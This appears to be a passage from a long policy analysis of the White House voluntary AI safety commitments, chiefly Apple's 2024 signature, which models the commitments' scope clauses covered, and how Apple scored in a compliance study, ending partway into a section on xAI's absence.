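# Apple's 2024 signature and the companies missing from the White House AI commitments

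## What the commitments asked and how companies came to be listed

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust that sixteen companies made to President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The United States had no national law on AI at the time, and the administration presented the promises as a stopgap. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document containing the first version of the commitments, says that managing the technology would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". Most of the best-known American developers signed, and Apple was the last, a year after the first group. Neither Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, nor any Chinese developer ever appeared on the list.

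How much anyone can infer from a company's presence on that list, or its absence, depends on what the companies promised and how they came to sign.

### The eight promises and the sixteen companies

In brief, each company undertook to:

1. red-team its major new models (test them by trying to make them behave dangerously or break their rules), using outside experts as well as its own staff;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments;
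3. protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the trained parameters that anyone would need to run them, against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. build watermarks or similar markers so that users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and which uses suit it;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
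8. develop advanced AI to help with large public problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the promises are much more specific than others. For red-teaming, the White House listed particular hazards, including help with biological or chemical weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's capacity to copy itself. Under the seventh promise, companies "commit generally" to goals such as empowering their safety teams and protecting children, which almost any company could probably claim to have done. The commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept its word, so Wang, Huang and colleagues had to write thirty yes-or-no indicators to score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

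The White House announced the signatories on three dates:

| Date | Companies |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 (first cohort) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 (second cohort) | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple |

The fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the first seven companies. A White House fact sheet from September 2023 lists the next eight, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) lists Apple.

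All seven companies in the first cohort were building large general-purpose models. Inflection, the least familiar of them, was a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. The second cohort was more mixed. Cohere and Stability AI trained models as their main business, but Nvidia is chiefly a chip designer, Scale AI prepared training data for other developers, and Palantir sold data-analysis software. Wang and colleagues objected that a promise to guard model weights seems out of place for a company that mostly does not develop models. Apple joined ten months after the second cohort. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI* (2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called this "a natural outgrowth" of Apple's June product launch.

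### Which models the promises covered

The commitments did not cover all of a signatory's products. Both versions of the text had a scope clause, which applied wherever a commitment mentioned particular models. Five of the eight commitments refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope": red-teaming, weight security, rewards for outside reports, watermarking and public reporting. The other three (information sharing, research on societal risks, and work on public problems) applied to a signatory whatever it was building.

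In July 2023 the first cohort's model-specific promises covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the promises concerned systems that nobody had yet released. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien singled out this explicit focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

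Under that wording, companies in the second cohort such as Adobe and Salesforce would have had no obligations under five of the eight commitments unless they built a model stronger than GPT-4. For September, the administration changed the threshold to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment" (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023).

The change brought in companies that trailed the frontier, because the commitments now covered their new flagship models, even those weaker than GPT-4. The commitments still excluded any new model weaker than its maker's best, so a company could release a smaller or cheaper system without having to red-team it or publish a report on it.

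An administration official said the September commitments would apply to the next system each company released, according to a Washington Post report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The commitments' text is narrower, because a company's next system need not be its strongest.

For the leading developers, the September clause may have been looser than the July one, depending on what "current" meant in July. If it meant July 2023, as the list of named models suggests, the threshold stayed at roughly GPT-4, and the July wording could cover a mid-sized model from 2024 that was much weaker than its own developer's best. The September wording would not have covered that model. The White House did not state in the September text whether the first seven companies should now follow it, and the announcement about Apple did not indicate which version Apple had accepted.

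Several other September edits gave companies more leeway. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and "contractual obligations". Companies had to attend to the listed hazards only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence in the preamble recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI. These allowances are reasonable for a list that included a chip designer and an image-software company, but they also mean that two signatories could have committed to rather different things.

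### How a company got onto the list

The administration ran the process. In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In May the President and Vice President convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all four companies signed in July. The administration also consulted twenty foreign governments about the commitments. On 20 July an official gave reporters the names of the seven companies, whose executives went to the White House the next day. Nick Clegg, then a president at Meta, welcomed what he called a "White House-led process", and the Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google,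 Meta, Microsoft* (2023), also credited Biden's administration with brokering the deal. In the second round, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, similarly convened the companies and announced their names.

It is much less clear whether a company could put itself forward. On the July call, officials would not confirm that anyone else was about to join, but one said that other companies might choose to and that "we welcome them choosing", according to *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. That amounts to an invitation to the whole industry, but neither version of the commitments sets out an application procedure or a test of eligibility, nor do the fact sheets that accompanied the three announcements. None of these documents names a company that the administration approached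 without success. The White House appears never to have published a procedure or a list of the companies it invited.

People who followed the commitments closely at the time could not work out how companies came to be listed. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a law firm note, mentioned smaller AI companies that had not been part of the White House conversations. In e-Discovery Team's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI*, a blog post from August 2023, a lawyer wondered whether the White House had not invited Apple, or had invited it and Apple "decided not to attend". More than a year later, the reporter of FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether the White House had ever asked xAI or whether the company's leadership had declined.

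To become a signatory, a company had to be in contact with the administration, whichever side reached out first, and then accept the commitments. The public record contains only the cases where both happened, so it doesn't show why the White House never named a particular developer as a signatory. That developer may have refused, never heard from the administration, been in talks that stalled, or not yet been an AI developer when the administration was drawing up its list.

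Apple was absent from the list in 2023 but signed the commitments in 2024. It may have refused at first and then changed its mind, or nobody may have asked it until it had a generative AI product to announce. Because a company's absence fits either explanation, showing that it refused requires other evidence, such as a statement from the company or an official's account of having approached it.

### No penalty and no monitor

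The commitments were never legally binding, as Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) noted when the second cohort signed. There was no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no benchmarks for judging a company's performance and reported that the White House said it could not provide a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. Zients promised NPR that the government would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments, but then conceded that it needed legislation.

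Wang and colleagues regard the lack of a monitor as the central design flaw. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, obliged a company to publish much. A signatory could keep or ignore most of the others without leaving any public trace.

One possible legal route to enforcing the commitments was through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers pointed out that the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and that it has treated broken public promises as deceptive. A company that announced the commitments and then disregarded them might have exposed itself to such a case, though the agency would have had trouble proving a breach of promises this loosely worded. Still, only companies that signed took on this risk, which gave a cautious legal department some reason to hesitate before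 signing.

The commitments had no end date. Companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...".

### After January 2025

The commitments were separate from Executive Order 14110, the order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023. The order built on the commitments and had legal force. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and that requirement ended immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

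The rescission did not cancel the commitments, which were company promises that predated the order and did not draw their force from it. Wang and colleagues write that they "were not undone". The possible exposure under Section 5 did not depend on the order either, because it rested on what the companies had said in public. But the White House no longer had an interest in reminding companies of what they had promised. After the November 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution had told FedScoop that she expected "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest".

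During those months, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would stick to the commitments, and only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied with general remarks about responsible AI or working with the new administration. The article included no answer from the other seven companies, including Apple.

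Google and Amazon, two of the vaguer or silent companies, gave fuller answers to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University that was preparing a review of the pledges. In correspondence published by the Brennan Center (2025), Google described its work on each commitment on 17 January 2025, three days before the rescission. Amazon replied on 28 January, eight days after the rescission, that it continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments". Amazon's reply is more telling because the administration then in office was not sympathetic to the commitments, so Amazon had less reason to affirm them just to please the government.

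Anthropic's position is less clear. In March 2025 People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that the company had removed the commitments from its website but said it still followed them. On its voluntary-commitments page, which it updated in July 2026, Anthropic labels each of its practices with the related pledges. The labels include the G7's international code of conduct and the safety commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but not the 2023 White House commitments. This omission is weak evidence of anything more than a change of emphasis, and it is not a withdrawal.

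The Trump administration made new arrangements and left the old ones alone. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That September, the President signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies.

It is unclear whether the 2023 promises have expired under their own terms. Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The framework covers dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights, which the commitments also addressed. The White House never specified whether a state law could count as regulation "covering substantially the same issues", or who would decide.

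## Apple's signature in July 2024

On 26 July 2024 the Biden administration published a progress report on its executive order on AI. In one sentence near the top, the White House announced that Apple had signed on, "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Almost all the rest of the report covered the work of federal agencies, such as draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, more than 200 new AI hires and a $23 million programme for privacy-enhancing technology.

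The first two cohorts each had their own announcement and White House event, but Apple's signature was announced on 26 July, a deadline set by the executive order. Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023 and given agencies 270 days to complete this batch of tasks. The government's schedule therefore determined the announcement date, and Apple may have agreed days or weeks earlier.

The administration also faced an election. Vice President Kamala Harris had just become the presumptive Democratic nominee, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that officials credited her with helping agencies meet their deadlines. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* described her as a leader in getting the commitments from companies.

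### The official line, the critics and Apple's silence

Ben Buchanan, who linked the signature to Apple's June product launch, also presented it as a sign that the industry widely accepted the commitments. He said in Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* that they had "really become the cornerstone of responsible AI innovation", which is almost the same wording as the fact sheet. That was generous, since Apple was the only company to join in the ten months after September 2023. He was more candid about the limits of executive action, saying "We will need Congress to act", though he doubted how much it would do in an election year.

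Apple faced mostly the same criticism as earlier signatories. Tech Brew reported that experts doubted pledges with such weak enforcement, and Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* noted that nobody could enforce the agreement. Neither article discussed which of Apple's models the promises covered.

Apple seems to have left public comment on its signature to the White House. Ayyub and Shakil's Reuters story, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, attributed the news to the White House alone, and the articles in FedScoop, Tech Brew and The Washington Times carried no comment from the company. OpenAI, by contrast, had posted the full text of the commitments on its own website a year earlier, in *Moving AI governance forward*.

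Three days after the announcement, Apple published a 47-page technical report on its new models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. The report does not mention the White House or the commitments, even though it has a long chapter on responsible AI. There, Apple's researchers describe red-teaming by internal and external testers and a list of 51 kinds of harmful content that they used to set policies. Some of this overlaps with what Apple had just promised the government, but the researchers present it as applying Apple's own four "Responsible AI principles".

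The omission is weak evidence of indifference. The researchers had probably written most of the report before 26 July, since its reference list includes web pages they consulted on 9 and 11 July. But the most detailed document Apple published that summer about the safety of its models does not show what the company thought it had agreed to.

### From announcement to launch

Apple announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, about six weeks before the White House named the company as a signatory. According to Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024), Apple then planned to let early adopters try a version over the summer and to release the features later in the year.

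The first test version of Apple's AI features came out within days of the signature. On Monday 29 July, Crouse (2024), in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that developers could try it that week in a beta of the iPhone software iOS 18.1. Apple was holding the features back from its main public update in September. On 9 September it confirmed that they would start to arrive in October, and on 28 October it released the first set as a free update for iPhones, iPads and Macs.

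Apple signed after announcing Apple Intelligence in June and three months before its public launch. Some accounts are unclear about this order. Tom's Guide's *Apple signs AI safety pact alongside OpenAI and Meta* presents the signature as following the release of the beta, and Wang and colleagues write that Apple committed after "the launch of its Apple Intelligence product", which is true only if "launch" means the June announcement. The order matters because one version of the commitments compared new models with a company's best existing model.

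### What Apple had built

Apple Intelligence was a set of features spread across Apple's operating systems. It could rewrite text, summarise emails and notifications, generate playful images and improve the voice assistant Siri. In an overview from June, Apple (2024) listed four kinds of model behind them, all of which it had made itself:

- a language model of about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone;
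- a larger language model that ran on Apple's own servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute;
- a coding model for Xcode, the program in which developers write software for Apple devices;
- an image generator.

Apple trained the server model from scratch on 6.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text), using 8,192 of Google's AI chips, and then trained it further on mathematics, code and longer documents. For the phone model, Apple's engineers cut down a model of 6.4 billion parameters and trained the smaller model partly to imitate a larger one. They then added small modules, called adapters, to the models for individual tasks such as summarising messages.

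Users could also access ChatGPT through Apple Intelligence. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, had signed the commitments in July 2023, so it was responsible for keeping any promises about the underlying model, while Apple's signature applied to Apple's own models.

### What the signature bound Apple to

Three of the eight promises applied to Apple regardless of what it was building. The other five, including red-teaming and public reporting, depended on which version of the scope clause Apple had accepted. The fact sheet refers only to "the voluntary commitments" that fifteen companies had made, which could mean either version.

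The better guess is that Apple signed the September 2023 version, because it was newer and its threshold suited companies behind the frontier, as Apple was. This is still a guess, and Wang and colleagues compare the two clauses without saying which applies to Apple.

The July 2023 clause almost certainly did not cover Apple's language models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, observed at the time that the clause left out any system no more capable than GPT-4. Apple's server model fell below that threshold in the company's own tests. Apple reported that human graders comparing answers to 1,393 prompts preferred its model's answer on 29.3% of them and GPT-4's on 38.8%, with ties on the rest. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Apple's model scored 35.5 and GPT-4 scored 78.0. Apple's model beat GPT-4 at calling software tools, but the clause concerned overall power.

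Apple ran these comparisons against a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so they don't quite settle how its model compared with the July 2023 version. Matching the older version would not have been enough, though, because the clause required a model to be stronger than the frontier. The phone model was weaker than the server model, scoring 61.4% to the server model's 75.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects.

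Apple's image generator is harder to classify. The July clause set a separate threshold for image models, using DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had introduced in 2022. A 2024 system could well have exceeded it, but Apple's technical report covers only text models and offers no comparison. If the July clause applied, the image generator may have been the only part of Apple Intelligence covered by all five model-specific promises.

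The September clause gives a different answer because its threshold was the best model the company had "produced". Apple had already produced its server model by 26 July, having shown test results for it in June. On a literal reading, that model therefore set the threshold, and neither it nor the weaker phone model was in scope. Apple could have launched both without red-teaming them or publishing a report on either, and the five promises would have first applied to its next, stronger model.

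The bar may have been even higher. Apple mentions that its training system could handle "larger models" than the server model. If Apple had already trained one, a new model would have had to beat that one too.

If "produced" meant "released", the commitments would demand more of Apple. Its best model on 26 July would be whatever it had released before Apple Intelligence, and both new language models would probably count as new and stronger. This reading fits the purpose of the commitments better, since a promise to test models before release makes little sense if it excludes the models a company is about to release. However, the wording weighs against this reading, because the July 2023 text refers to "currently released models" and the September 2023 text uses "produced" instead.

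The two clauses differ more clearly in how they apply to Apple's later models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a follow-up under the same title, describes a new server model that scored 80.2% on MMLU, up from about 75% the year before, though the two test set-ups may differ. If the new model was stronger than anything else Apple had trained, the September clause covered it. But it trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so it was not above the industry frontier in 2025. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports independent tests in which Apple's server model scored well below the leading systems on standard benchmarks and, with one prompting method, noticeably below Apple's published figures. A pledge tied to the industry frontier would probably have placed no model-specific duties on any of Apple's server models so far.

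Senator Mark Warner had warned of this kind of gap in August 2023, when he wrote to AI companies that less capable models outside the commitments were also open to misuse and security compromise. Apple's case fits the warning, because its models were less capable than frontier models and reached the public through a free update to devices people already owned.

### Why Apple did not sign in 2023

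The press at the time mostly explained why Apple would want to sign before a launch. Engadget suggested that the company "may be hoping to ward off regulatory scrutiny" of its AI tools. GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden's pledge* described Apple as cooperating with the administration and signalling that it would act responsibly. Both explanations are conjecture, and neither article cites anyone at Apple or in government. The product calendar lends them some support, as does how little signing required of Apple, at least on the literal reading of the September clause. But the executive order's deadline fixed the day of the announcement, so the timing is weaker evidence of Apple's motives than it looks.

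Another possible explanation for Apple's delay is that it is habitually wary of joint pledges, but the evidence for this is weak. Wang and colleagues found that at the end of 2024 Apple was outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association on AI safety, and unaffiliated with C2PA, the coalition behind a widely used standard for labelling the origin of images and other media. However, nine other signatories were also outside the Forum, and all of them except Inflection had signed in September 2023. Stability AI was also unaffiliated with C2PA, and it signed ten months before Apple. Apple did belong to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group that included all sixteen signatories. Crouse called Apple "relatively cautious", but she was writing about how it releases AI products, not about joint pledges.

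The explanation that Apple didn't sign in 2023 because it lacked a product has better support. Apple announced its generative AI features well after Google and Microsoft had begun experimenting with theirs, and it signed within weeks of the announcement. Buchanan's "natural outgrowth" remark also supports this explanation, and he was an official in a position to know. However, he was explaining why Apple signed in 2024, not why it hadn't signed in 2023.

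The lack of a product can't fully explain why Apple didn't sign earlier, because the administration had already accepted Nvidia, Palantir and Scale AI, none of which was mainly a model developer. The July clause covered only future models, so a company could have signed it with nothing on the market. Apple was also preparing to train large models by then. In 2023 it released AXLearn, the software it later used to train the models for Apple Intelligence.

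Apple's absence from the first two cohorts doesn't show whether anyone asked it to join. Neither Buchanan's published comments nor the fact sheet mentions an earlier approach. It is therefore also conjecture that nobody asked, but it fits with Apple's lack of a product. Officials who were recruiting well-known AI developers had little reason to press Apple before June 2024, and Apple had little reason to volunteer. This is probably the most likely explanation, and it doesn't require Apple to have refused anything in 2023, though it doesn't rule out a refusal.

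## How Apple scored against the pledges it signed

Nobody was responsible for checking whether Apple kept its promises. Wang and colleagues tried to assess all sixteen signatories, and Apple came last, meeting 4 of their 30 indicators (13.3%). The average score was 53.3%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. Apple's score is a fair measure of how little the company had published by the end of 2024, but a much poorer guide to whether it had broken its promises.

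### How the scoring worked

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the commitments. For example, a company counted as empowering its trust and safety team only if it named the team and showed that the team had the resources or authority to deal with risks.

Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool for anything a company had done since the start of 2023. For indicators about a particular model, they generally looked at the company's flagship. A score of zero meant they had found no adequate evidence, whether or not the company was doing what it had promised.

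Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because about half of the final scores were passes. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a gap of one or two points is very weak evidence of a difference between companies. Apple finished seven points behind the next-lowest companies.

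| Promise | Tied to particular models? | Indicators | Apple met | Average, all signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes | 3 | 0 | 35% |
| Information sharing | No | 4 | 1 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Yes | 3 | 0 | 23% |
| Rewards for outside reports | Yes | 2 | 0 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Yes | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Yes | 7 | 1 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | No | 4 | 2 | 55% |
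| Work on large public problems | No | 3 | 0 | 35% |

### Apple's four points and its near misses

Apple earned its four points for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, reporting its models' capabilities, publishing AI safety research and advancing privacy. All sixteen companies met the first two criteria. For safety research, Wang and colleagues cited a paper on making language models less toxic by damping individual neurons. For privacy, they cited Apple's published research and Private Cloud Compute. The scoring had no baseline, so it can't show whether signing changed anything at Apple.

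Apple came close to earning some of the points it missed. Its 2024 technical report described red-teaming by people inside and outside the company, but Wang and colleagues gave no point for internal red-teaming because Apple had not listed the risks its testers covered. They gave none for external red-teaming because the report did not describe a detailed programme. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the external point for taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which seems generous by comparison.

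Apple also published safety evaluations, including how its models responded to adversarial prompts. It got no point for them because the criteria required tests for severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia lost the same point for the same reason. Apple also failed the indicator on reporting the results of adversarial testing, which is harder to explain because its figures on adversarial prompts are arguably such results.

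With all four of these disputed points, Apple would have scored 8 out of 30 and still been last. The same leniency would also have helped Adobe, Inflection and Salesforce, because Wang and colleagues found these companies' accounts of their own red-teaming too thin.

Other zeros are harder to dispute. Apple was the only signatory that got no point for stating what its models should not be used for. Several companies earned this easy point by listing prohibited uses in their terms of service. Apple had extended its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, to Private Cloud Compute but not to the AI models running on it. Its technical report discussed only one limitation, which concerned the general use of language models as graders, not Apple's own models.

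### The zero on marking AI-generated content

Apple did worst relative to other companies on watermarks and similar markers, where fourteen of the sixteen signatories got full scores. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, the information stored inside an image file. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had done so. They also found no sign that Apple marked audio, offered a tool for checking whether an image came from its software, or worked with other companies on a common standard.

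Apple did not need to join the labelling coalition C2PA to earn points here. Stability AI was not a member either, but it got three of the four points, mainly because it had built C2PA's labels into its service.

The 92% average is misleading, though, because eight companies received all four points automatically when their flagship models produced neither audio nor images. One of them, Inflection, wrote in January 2025 that it did "not yet have a formal watermarking system in place". Wang and colleagues also list a set of language models as Apple's flagship, but they held Apple to this promise because it had an image generator as well. That seems right, and they treated Meta and Microsoft similarly. But it means Apple lost four points that a company with only text models could not lose.

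A fairer comparison excludes these four indicators for every company. Apple then scores 4 out of 26, and the next-lowest companies, including Adobe and Inflection, score 7. Apple is still last, but by three points instead of seven.

### Which promises applied to Apple in 2024

Wang and colleagues scored every company's flagship model, whether or not the commitments covered it. This matters for Apple because its 2024 language models probably fell outside both versions of the scope clause.

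Of the 30 indicators, 19 cover the five promises tied to particular models, and Apple met 1 of those 19. The other 11 cover the three unconditional promises, which clearly bound Apple. It met 3 of these, the same number as Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Stability AI, and below the average of between 5 and 6.

The marking indicator for working with other companies on a technical framework may belong in this unconditional group, because the promise begins "More generally" and does not mention models in scope. Counting it would put Apple one point behind the other five companies, though three of those five received the point automatically.

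The scope clause is a legalistic defence in any case. The July wording would not have required most companies to report on the models they had in 2024, yet Cohere published its model's limitations, intended uses and prohibited uses. Apple could have done the same for its own models.

Apple also had only five months after signing, while the other companies had at least fifteen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but it probably matters less than it seems, because they credited anything done since the start of 2023, including work that predated a company's signature. A statement of prohibited uses needn't take five months to write. Lack of time is a better excuse for the image labels, which Apple had announced but might not yet have documented.

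### Whether early signatories did better

The first cohort averaged 69.0% and the second 44.6%. Apple, the last company to sign, had the lowest score. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier signatories generally score higher. They doubt that extra time explains this, since both cohorts had more than fifteen months to meet the commitments, and suggest that the first cohort's business practices fit the commitments better.

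Inflection signed in July 2023 but scored 36.7%, well below the second cohort's average. The other six companies in the first cohort averaged 74.4%, and they were also the only signatories in the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. Inflection was therefore the only early signatory outside the Forum, and it scored like the other companies outside it.

One company is not enough to show that membership matters rather than timing. Most of the Forum's members were also large companies with advanced models and plenty of staff to write safety documents, so their type of business may explain why they signed early, why they joined and how they scored. These data do not support the view that early signers were more sincere than Apple.

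Membership also raised the scores directly, because Wang and colleagues gave the six members two points for sharing information through the Forum. Without those two indicators, members would average about 73% and the other ten companies about 42%, so most of the gap would remain.

The published figures contain an inconsistency. The scores printed for the eight companies in the second cohort average 42.9%, not 44.6%. Adobe's 36.7% might look like the mistake, but the detailed results confirm its 11 passes. The mismatch comes from Palantir and Scale AI, which the text also puts at 36.7%:

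- **Palantir** has 14 passes in the detailed results, or 46.7%. Three of them are automatic points for the security of model weights, which it received because it was not a frontier developer. The lower figure apparently predates those points.
- **Scale AI** has 12 passes in the summary grid, or 40%, but 11 in the detailed results. The two disagree about whether it shared safety information with other companies.

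The 44.6% average uses the higher figure for both companies. Palantir's three points are also why Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. These differences don't affect Apple's score.

### What companies said when asked

Some companies were doing more than they had published, judging by their replies to the Brennan Center's December 2024 inquiries. Inflection had scored zero on weight security because its public documents described limits on access to data and code but not to weights. It replied on 16 January 2025 that it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff who had passed additional background checks handle them. Stability AI had scored zero on internal red-teaming but replied that it had set up an internal programme in June 2024.

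These are the companies' own claims. The Brennan Center was mainly reviewing a separate pledge on AI and elections, signed by 27 companies (Brennan Center, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). In rating companies on that pledge, it accepted their statements in good faith and did not check them against outside information (Brennan Center, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025).

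Eighteen months after promising outside red-teaming, Inflection replied that it was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. In its reply, OpenAI listed stories about customers such as Indeed and Moderna under the promise to help citizens understand AI, an indicator that Wang and colleagues found no company had met. Microsoft received questions about both the White House commitments and the election pledge, but its written reply covered only the pledge.

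Palantir objected that most of the commitments were written for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and that this was not its business. The objection is reasonable, and Wang and colleagues made a similar one about the design of the commitments. It applies less to Apple, which trains its own models.

The Brennan Center's published correspondence includes no request to Apple and no reply from the company. The file consists of companies' replies, usually with the original requests attached, so it can't show whether Apple ignored a request or never received one.

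FedScoop contacted Apple in late 2024, but its article included no answer from the company. Whether a company reassured FedScoop seems to have had little to do with how much it had documented. None of the three companies that reaffirmed the commitments scored above 50%, while the two that declined to comment, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored 80.0% and 73.3%. IBM used its reply to oppose "mandatory third-party audits".

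Wang and colleagues name eight signatories other than Apple that had voluntarily published material on their conduct under the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The main press inquiry into compliance also left out Apple, because MIT Technology Review questioned only the first seven signatories. Its article came out four days before the White House announced Apple's signature.

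Apple met one of the seven indicators for public reporting, while every other signatory met at least three. Because the commitment was to publish, Apple's silence does not excuse its score. Its only real defence is that its 2024 models were out of scope.

### Apple's record after 2024

That defence weakened in 2025, because the September 2023 clause may well have covered Apple's new server model. If it did, the sixth promise called for Apple to publish the model's significant limitations, its appropriate uses and the safety tests behind its release, as well as benchmark results.

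Even the reporting point Apple earned in 2024 was a modest achievement, because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had described its model's capabilities, not whether the description was accurate. The independent tests in 2026 did not fully reproduce Apple's published figures.

The White House commitments did not require a safety framework, meaning a published plan for spotting dangerous capabilities and deciding what to do about them. Such plans are central to the Seoul commitments, which sixteen developers, including OpenAI and Google but not Apple, made in May 2024. OpenAI and Google both told the Brennan Center about their frameworks. OpenAI's dates from December 2023, and Google's covers severe risks such as sophisticated cyber capabilities. A framework is less urgent for a developer whose own models trail the most advanced ones.

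Apple also relies on other companies' models. It gave users access to ChatGPT through Apple Intelligence and has since turned to Google for models. OpenAI and Google both belong to the first cohort, and Google scored 76.7%. Apple's 13.3% is therefore a poor guide to the testing behind some of the most capable AI its customers can use.

The commitments are also unclear about what Apple must do when it builds another company's model into its products. The September clause refers to models "produced by the company making the commitment". A model that Google trained and Apple then adapted might count as Google's, Apple's or both. If it counted only as Google's, Apple could offer its customers much stronger AI without any new duty to red-team it or report on it.

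Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. They gave Microsoft a point for a tool that identifies images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through Microsoft's cloud service. But when scoring information sharing with the government, they looked only for evidence about Microsoft's own models, not the OpenAI models it resells. They recommend tailoring future commitments either to individual companies or to roles in the supply chain. Apple could then have separate duties as the developer of its own models and as the distributor of OpenAI's and Google's.

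## xAI, which missed the 2023 commitments and joined later agreements

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never followed Apple onto the list, and nobody involved has publicly explained why. FedScoop could not find out in late 2024 whether the White House had ever asked it. The following July, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote only that xAI "did not publicly agree" to the commitments. No later statement by xAI, Musk or a former official seems to have settled the matter.

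The company now belongs to Musk's rocket firm SpaceX and calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026), but it made most of its safety promises as xAI.

### What xAI had built when others signed

| Date | White House announcement | xAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | First cohort | Public for nine days, with no model |
| 12 September 2023 | Second cohort | Training its first model, Grok 1 |
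| 26 July 2024 | Apple | Eight months after releasing Grok 1 |

xAI could hardly have joined the first cohort. Musk founded it in March 2023, and Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported its public unveiling on 12 July. By then the White House had been talking to other developers since April. xAI (2025) later disclosed, in an appendix to a safety framework, that it began training Grok 1 in about August 2023.

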